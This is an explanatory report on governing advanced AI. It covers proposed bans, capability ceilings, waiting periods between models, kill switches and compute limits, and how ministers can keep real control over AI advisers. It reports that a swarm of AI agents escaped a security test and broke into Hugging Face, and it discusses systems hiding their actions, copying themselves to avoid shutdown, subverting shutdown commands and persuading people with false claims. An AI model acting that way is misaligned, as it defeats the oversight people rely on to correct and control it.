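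The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, adds physical and political limits. Machines cannot simulate exactly how materials behave, so designers still have to build things, watch them fail and try again. He heard an engineer from a leading AI company predict that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for it, unionised workers fear automation, businesses don't want the streets torn up, and in some places armed gangs profit from reselling water. He thinks a superintelligence might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them. That may be too strong, since a system that could work out how to compensate the workers or trace the gangs' money would be some help to a mayor who wanted to act.

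These obstacles slow down only the uses of AI that require other people's cooperation. Bringing a new drug into use requires patients, doctors and a regulator, but someone can break into a hospital's computers without their help. OpenAI's 722 papers disrupted mathematicians' research plans, and OpenAI did not have to persuade any university to reorganise first. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its harms.

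Slow adoption does not guarantee that governments will respond in time. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says policymakers took well over a decade to recognize the effects of social media, and he expects similar problems with AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want institutions to change faster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe institutions as a source of stability that still needs serious reform. If clinical trials will delay new drugs, for example, they want to ask how to make the trials faster.

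Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said in a July talk that his framework holds "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor acknowledged they were more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. They still doubted it would lead to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Narayanan also said in the July talk that AI was nowhere near the great "Eureka moments" of science. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis four months later is evidence against that claim, though it fits his view that AI advances fastest where software can check the answer.

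### Adoption in 2026

Surveys of companies mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. The share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031, although adoption rarely follows a straight line. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, reported that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent, which resembles the period when factory owners had electricity but had not yet moved their machines.

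Access to AI is also a poor measure of how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched users to such a model automatically, so they didn't have to learn when to choose one.

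The surveys cannot show what would happen if developers built systems that could do a whole job. A company could then replace a department instead of training its staff to work differently. Narayanan replies that people once expected electric power to be a drop-in replacement too. National averages can also hide the adopters who matter most to political order. An army or a tax office counts for little in a survey of firms, but automating either could change what a government needs from its people.

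### When governments have moved quickly

Institutions have sometimes changed much faster than in Ogburn's examples. On 22 May 1940, with German troops on the Channel coast, Parliament took one day to pass a law that let the British government direct anyone's labour and take control of any property. The United States turned its income tax into a mass tax during the same war. About four million Americans paid it in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, after Congress lowered the exemptions and made employers deduct the tax from wages, as they still do.

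The British government acted almost as fast on 20 March 2020, when it announced that it would pay 80 per cent of the wages of employees who had no work because of the pandemic, up to £2,500 a month. Employers could claim the money a month later, and the scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs. This was possible because employers had been reporting wages to the tax authority every payday since 2013. The authority had no such records for self-employed people, so their scheme opened later, relied on old tax returns and left out people who had recently become self-employed. In the United States, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computers were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former wage.

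In these emergencies nearly everyone could see the danger, and governments could borrow heavily to meet it. They also built on existing payrolls, tax offices and armies. Governments still made serious mistakes. In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944, and Congress did not apologise until 1988. The British wage scheme's loss of an estimated £3.5 billion to fraud and error seems minor by comparison.

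AI may never produce an emergency that everyone recognises, just as no one could have named the day Engels' pause began. Governments can shorten the lag by slowing the technology or by deciding some things in advance. Since 1970 American federal law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit in states where unemployment passes a set level, without a new vote each time. The extra weeks have often started too late, and Congress has repeatedly added emergency programmes. A similar law could raise public payments automatically whenever wages fell well behind output. But legislators would have to agree on the formula, and on who pays, while many of them saw no need for the law.

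## Forbidding, capping or slowing smarter-than-human AI

If institutions cannot adapt quickly enough, governments can try to slow AI down instead. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading companies did. An October 2025 statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office to halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes both documents.

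These demands grew stronger in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. By the end of November, American politicians and companies had proposed four kinds of restriction.

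| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI until rules exist | A new cabinet-level agency and the criminal courts | Bill in Congress |
| OpenAI's ceiling | How far AI may exceed people | Not specified | Company proposal |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a new model to build its successor | A federal agency that could block models | Outline of a law, with a shorter voluntary trial at Anthropic |
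| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Models involved in a serious incident | The federal government | Bill in Congress |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September. According to a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison,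 according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* likens the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

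The first definition sets a much lower bar than most researchers do, because a system only has to match people to meet it. A ban based on it would preserve humans' lead over machines, rather than only stop machines from getting far ahead. But a court would have to decide which people to compare the system with. If the standard is an average adult, prosecutors might have a case against products already on sale, since Ethan Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most experts at most computer work. If the standard is the best expert in every field, a system that was superhuman only at hacking and designing weapons would be legal. This ambiguity matters more in a criminal law than in a company's promise, because courts can strike down a criminal law for being vague. The US Supreme Court did this to part of a sentencing law in 2015 because nobody could reliably tell which crimes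 it covered.

The second definition would cover the narrow but dangerous system. However, nobody can safely test whether an AI system could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to infer this from smaller experiments. The statement from Sanders's office, quoted by Gizmodo, also mentions the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which testers can check for directly.

Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a company could break the ban unintentionally, before an inspector could prevent it. The temporary pause avoids this problem by stopping development before anyone knows how capable the next system would be. The pause is politically difficult because it would halt development at some of the country's most valuable companies until Congress had created an agency and the agency had written its rules. In September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats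 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, although Sanders has found an ally against data centres in Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Casar was still campaigning for the bill on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he responded to Amodei's latest proposals by writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

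### A ceiling that could rise

OpenAI published its proposal the same day. A year earlier, in *AI progress and recommendations*, the company had argued that AI roughly as capable as the systems of the time should face minimal extra regulation, and had treated superintelligence as a separate case. By September it wanted mandatory national rules based on what models can do, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

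In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is vastly beyond their understanding. Tony Rost reached a similar conclusion about legitimacy and accountability. A cap would address his argument by limiting how far AI capabilities exceed those of people, so that people could still judge what AI systems do.

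The limit could rise if safety techniques improved enough to give people confidence in more capable systems, or if people became more capable themselves. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first test to be whether people can monitor a model, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that, in the longer term, the public will face a choice about "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

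OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose it gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives an average of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which here is about 1.39. Lower scores mean better predictions.

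OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for the company's models on its internal code. The third column below expresses each score as a number of equally likely choices, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
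| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Perplexity has one large advantage over the definitions in the Sanders-Casar bill, because developers can predict a model's score before they build it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final score from test runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, according to its 2023 technical report on the model. An inspector could therefore refuse permission for a training run likely to cross the limit. But nobody can yet predict what a model with a given score will be able to do. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, so the first limit would have to be partly a guess.

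Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements made after the initial training. Models that reason at length before answering became far more capable without scoring better. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. A company could therefore stay below the ceiling and still sell much more capable systems. Microsoft's head of AI objects that scores from different companies are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own scores because they come from private code.

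Perplexity also doesn't show how far AI has got ahead of people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next token and found that they did worse than even fairly small language models. By that measure, machines surpassed humans years ago, long before they could do most human jobs. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and those would have to compare AI with people. The company has not proposed a number for the first limit, a date, or anyone to enforce it.

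### A waiting period between models

Amodei's two essays propose slowing AI down without setting a point at which it must stop. In the first, published in September, he asked companies to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. He also asked democratic governments and companies to agree on a safe pace, and the United States to seek an understanding with China.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline of legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A government agency could block a model's training or release if the risk was unacceptable or its abilities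 had outgrown its safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety research immediately but would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The delay would also give people time to study the model.

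The wait would slow research by much less than 60 days per model, because researchers could keep using the previous one. If the new model would let them work 20 per cent faster, they would do as much in 60 days with the old model as in 50 with the new one, and so lose ten days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

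A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them large enough to count as a much more capable model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. The wait would start when the company sent an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model, which the auditor could later use to check that the company was using exactly the version it had registered.

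Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Access alone has not been enough in banking. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had not forced the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. Evaluators embedded in AI companies may also see less than Amodei intended. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

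Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Such restraint puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals do not share it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported it as a promise to "self-police". Amodei welcomes it but, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company breaking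 its word could endanger the public.

In private, Anthropic asked for a weaker law. Its draft bill, circulated in October and described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other part of the government could intervene. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft would also override some state laws on AI risk, whereas Amodei's essay says that states should be free to go further in most areas. In Congress, a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt dangerous models, and senators from both parties have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

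### An emergency stop

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu proposed in July, would allow AI to advance but give the US government the power to turn it off. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that companies would have to tell the government about incidents and faults. The response could range from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.

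The government has already stopped two models without such a law. Export restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to them on 12 June, and it restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. Lieu considers it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to use an export law because it had no power designed for the purpose. The episode shows that a government can shut down a model when a cooperative company runs it in data centres the company controls. A shutdown would not work for models that developers have published for download, since nobody can recall the copies, and a thief could keep running a stolen model.

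A government also has to know that something is wrong before it can use an off switch. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. The attack had been over for a week by then, so a switch in Washington would not have stopped it. A more capable system might hide its actions for longer, or copy itself elsewhere before it was shut off.

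Shutdowns will also become more disruptive as organisations come to depend on AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying surgery. An official who expected similar disruption might hesitate to use the switch until the danger was beyond doubt. A graded response would reduce this problem, because slowing one system is much less disruptive than stopping all of them. Even a perfect switch would only let people stop a machine, not help them judge whether it was governing them well.

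### Limits on computing power

Since nobody can measure intelligence directly, many laws instead go by the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers know this number in advance, and they cannot easily hide the data centres needed to perform so many calculations. The EU's AI Act and a framework that Anthropic published in June both use a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require government testing of any model above 10²⁶.

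Such thresholds become less effective as programmers find ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations in December 2026 would need about 10²⁵ by March 2029, well below the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

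Regulators could lower the computing-power threshold on a schedule, but as training becomes cheaper, more organisations will be able to reach any given level of ability and so fall under the law. A rule that applied to five companies at first might eventually apply to thousands of universities and small firms. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from Anthropic in which the criteria would be reviewed every year and later replaced with tests of ability. Zvi quotes a METR researcher who, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure because much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

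*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating large AI developers instead of their models, much as financial regulators supervise banks whose products change every year. This would also cover the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, which increasingly determine what the model can do. The approach would work as long as only large companies can build the most dangerous systems. An outright ban has to cover small laboratories too, because a single one could defeat it.

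### Whether China would comply

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Freedom Bunker quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculated would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, and the year or two he hoped for in September would use up all of it. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres.

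Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than any plausible American lead over China would allow (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

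Reuters reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Neither step limits what either country may build, but reporting incidents to each other might make it easier for the two governments to discuss limits.

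Whether a treaty would hold depends largely on whether each side could catch the other cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. By contrast, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched each side destroy its weapons, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700. Large data centres, like missiles, are hard to hide, because satellites can see them and they need a great deal of electricity. More efficient algorithms are easier to hide, since a few people in an ordinary building can develop them. As algorithms improve, the same capabilities require fewer chips, so a treaty based on counting chips would be easiest to enforce now and harder each year.

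### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. AI systems then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes today's models do show how alignment can fail. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. It also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This suggests that there was plenty to do, but it does not show that anyone can align a superintelligence. Lifland doubts that researchers will be able to do that within a year or two.

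Biologists once made good use of a pause in research. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on precautions, and the US government issued rules in June 1976. But they knew what they had to decide, and few stood to lose money by waiting. Governments have often wasted time they gave themselves, as the EU did before it postponed its main rules for high-risk AI.

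A pause could also leave society worse off when it ended. If companies kept buying chips and improving their algorithms during the pause, they could then make several years' progress in a few months. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt and later resume from a weaker position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, in which governments adjust the speed of AI progress to what institutions can handle, but says no one yet knows what this would mean in practice.

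### The case for not restricting AI

Amodei describes how people can die when progress is delayed. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent one death in ten from the day it arrived, a delay of 126 days would lead to about 2 million deaths, or one for every 4,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the probability that AI kills everyone by more than one in 4,000 (0.025 percentage points). People who think AI poses a serious risk of extinction will think a reduction of that size is easy to achieve, but those who think the risk is negligible, or that 126 days would do nothing to reduce it, will see no benefit to offset the 2 million deaths.

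Trump's argument against strict AI rules is about national power. He has said that they could slow American progress, and has cited the danger of China catching up to justify lighter ones. If China did catch up, American restrictions would only change which country ended human pre-eminence. The argument is weaker against limits that China also accepts, and against measures that help the United States keep its lead, such as protecting models from theft.

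Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object for a different reason. They expect AI to spread slowly, so they see no need for emergency measures, and they warn that drastic restrictions could do harm by concentrating AI in a few hands. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening computer security, so that no single failure is disastrous. Resilience would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, but it may be insufficient if one system could attack many defences at once, faster than people could repair them.

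Other opponents distrust the people who would write and enforce the rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei wants regulations that would give control of the industry to auditors with personal and financial ties to Anthropic. The essay does not show that those auditors would be biased, but an agency could reduce the risk of bias by choosing and paying them. Anthropic's October draft would have let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

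Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination supports him. An official who could switch off any AI system at will would have unchecked power over everyone who relied on one, and could threaten to shut off the systems of a newspaper or an opposition party. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic's draft did, would limit that power, but a court may take days to decide, which could be too slow when officials have only minutes to stop an attack. American law already lets officials act first in some emergencies and answer to a judge soon afterwards. Police may arrest a suspect without a warrant, for instance, but must normally bring the case before a judge within 48 hours.

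## Keeping human decisions effective inside government

Even if governments slow AI development, they may one day have AI advisers more capable than any minister. The common proposal that AI systems should advise and people should decide may not keep human decisions effective, because a person can hold the power to decide without influencing the outcome. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, for example, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A minister's power to reject AI advice could become a similar formality without anyone intending it.

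### A minister and an AI-drafted budget

A human decision is effective if the outcome depends on the person's own judgement. This requires authority, information, time, the ability to judge and the power to replace the AI adviser. These five conditions apply to the person in charge of an AI system, whereas Tony Rost's six tests apply to the system that receives a role in government.

Suppose a finance minister must approve a 40,000-line budget drafted by an AI system. She has authority if no money can be spent until she signs. A constitution can require her signature, but the requirement has little effect if the system also runs the treasury's payments and can release the money without her.

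She also needs information from sources other than the system she is checking. If the system wrote the draft, the summary and the economic forecast, and also answers her questions, she may notice a contradiction but probably not an omission. Accounts from the spending departments, or a forecast from an independent office, would give her something to compare its work with.

If she has three ten-hour days to read the budget, she has 2.7 seconds per line. She could instead check 200 random lines, which is a good defence against careless work. If one line in every hundred contains a mistake, she has about an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one faulty line. But sampling is a poor defence against deliberate deception, because if the draft contains a single bad line, such as a payment to a favoured contractor, her chance of picking it is 0.5 per cent.

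Extra time to review a draft budget is of little use to an official unless she can recognise a bad item. She can probably tell that a village of 90 people does not need a second bridge, but she may be unable to judge an assumption about how a tax will affect investment in ten years. She can still decide whether schools matter more than roads, provided that the draft presents this as a choice and does not bury it among thousands of figures.

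Finally, she must be able to get a budget from someone else. If the ministry has dismissed the officials who used to write budgets and only one company supplies the system, rejecting the draft could leave the country without a budget. Much of the US federal government closed for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. A minister who expects a similar shutdown if she rejects the draft will sign it even if she dislikes it.

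### When people work with more capable systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small.

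When people alone did better than the AI alone, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In one study, people alone identified birds in photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust advice about it. It made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice or showed how confident it was.

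The AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete, but some newer research has found similar results. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who used GPT-4 to diagnose written cases scored about the same as doctors who did not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. As AI systems improve, human involvement will lower accuracy in more kinds of government work.

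When a minister can only approve or reject an AI's decisions, her veto improves the result only if the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100 and she overrules it in ten. If the AI was wrong in four of those ten, she corrects four decisions and spoils six, which leaves 93 right. Her vetoes improve the overall result only if more than half of them correct errors.

This is a reason to veto routine decisions sparingly, but a much weaker argument against vetoing rare and serious ones. If one of the four errors would have bankrupted the pension system, spoiling six minor decisions to prevent it may have been justified. A minister may also reject an accurate plan because she disagrees with its aims, which a measure of accuracy does not capture.

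Dividing the task may work better than giving a person the last word on all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening has since tested the idea on more than 100,000 women. An AI system sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one. This method found 29 per cent more cancers, with 44 per cent less reading, than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. An AI system could pick out the riskiest budget lines in the same way. The minister would then have time to study them, but the system would decide which lines she saw.

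A human veto may also become less effective as people get used to AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4 per cent of the time before they began using it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed, but if reliance on AI caused the decline, officials who always start from an AI draft could lose the ability to judge one.

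### When the adviser is also more persuasive

A minister may never use her veto if her AI adviser can talk her out of her doubts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy proposals in written conversations, and measured how far each changed the other person's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The human experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had three weeks to prepare. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

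The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the other side had made things up.

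A minister who asks an AI adviser to justify itself could therefore become more convinced without becoming better informed. A government could reduce this risk by requiring short briefings with a few claims that officials have checked. Waiting before signing might also help, since AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether a few days is enough. Their participants were online volunteers who talked for about 14 minutes and did not have a minister's staff to argue back for them. The size of the effect inside a government is therefore unknown.

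### Decisions reserved to humans by law

The simplest safeguard is a list of decisions that only a person may make. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A law could also reserve decisions about prison sentences, taxes and declarations of war for people. They would then have the legal authority to decide, but they might still be unable to judge AI systems' advice, and a long list would leave them little time for each decision.

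Courts can make it harder to satisfy such a law by signing without real review. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. A court could apply similar reasoning to a minister who approved every AI draft within minutes.

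Officials might also approve every AI draft because the drafts are good. Airports face the same difficulty in judging luggage screeners, who rarely see a real weapon, so they insert fake weapons into the X-ray images to check whether the screeners notice. A government could plant known errors in AI drafts, count how many its officials catch, and remove any they miss before anyone acts on the drafts.

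### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The national information society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

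The legal change was much smaller than the announcement suggested. The presidential decrees on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Diella's avatar addressed parliament during Rama's speaking time, in a speech that included a complaint that people had called it unconstitutional.

Thirty-nine opposition deputies challenged the decrees, and the Constitutional Court rejected their case on 8 October 2026. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the reasons, which the court published a month later. The court described Diella as a data-processing platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently. It held that technology cannot transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials, and that an official who uses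 AI remains responsible for the result. It also called for human oversight and a way to suspend a system if its data might have been manipulated.

The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the appointment was constitutional, because it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the deputies had chosen, according to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions down.

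There is little sign that Diella has awarded any tenders. A year after the announcement, Pérez reported that Diella's role in tenders was unclear and that nobody had named a person legally responsible for its decisions. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that Albania's economy minister described AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn. In a video message reported in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents on e-Albania, but described procurement as future work. An expert cited in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) considers Diella an ordinary online service with a face.

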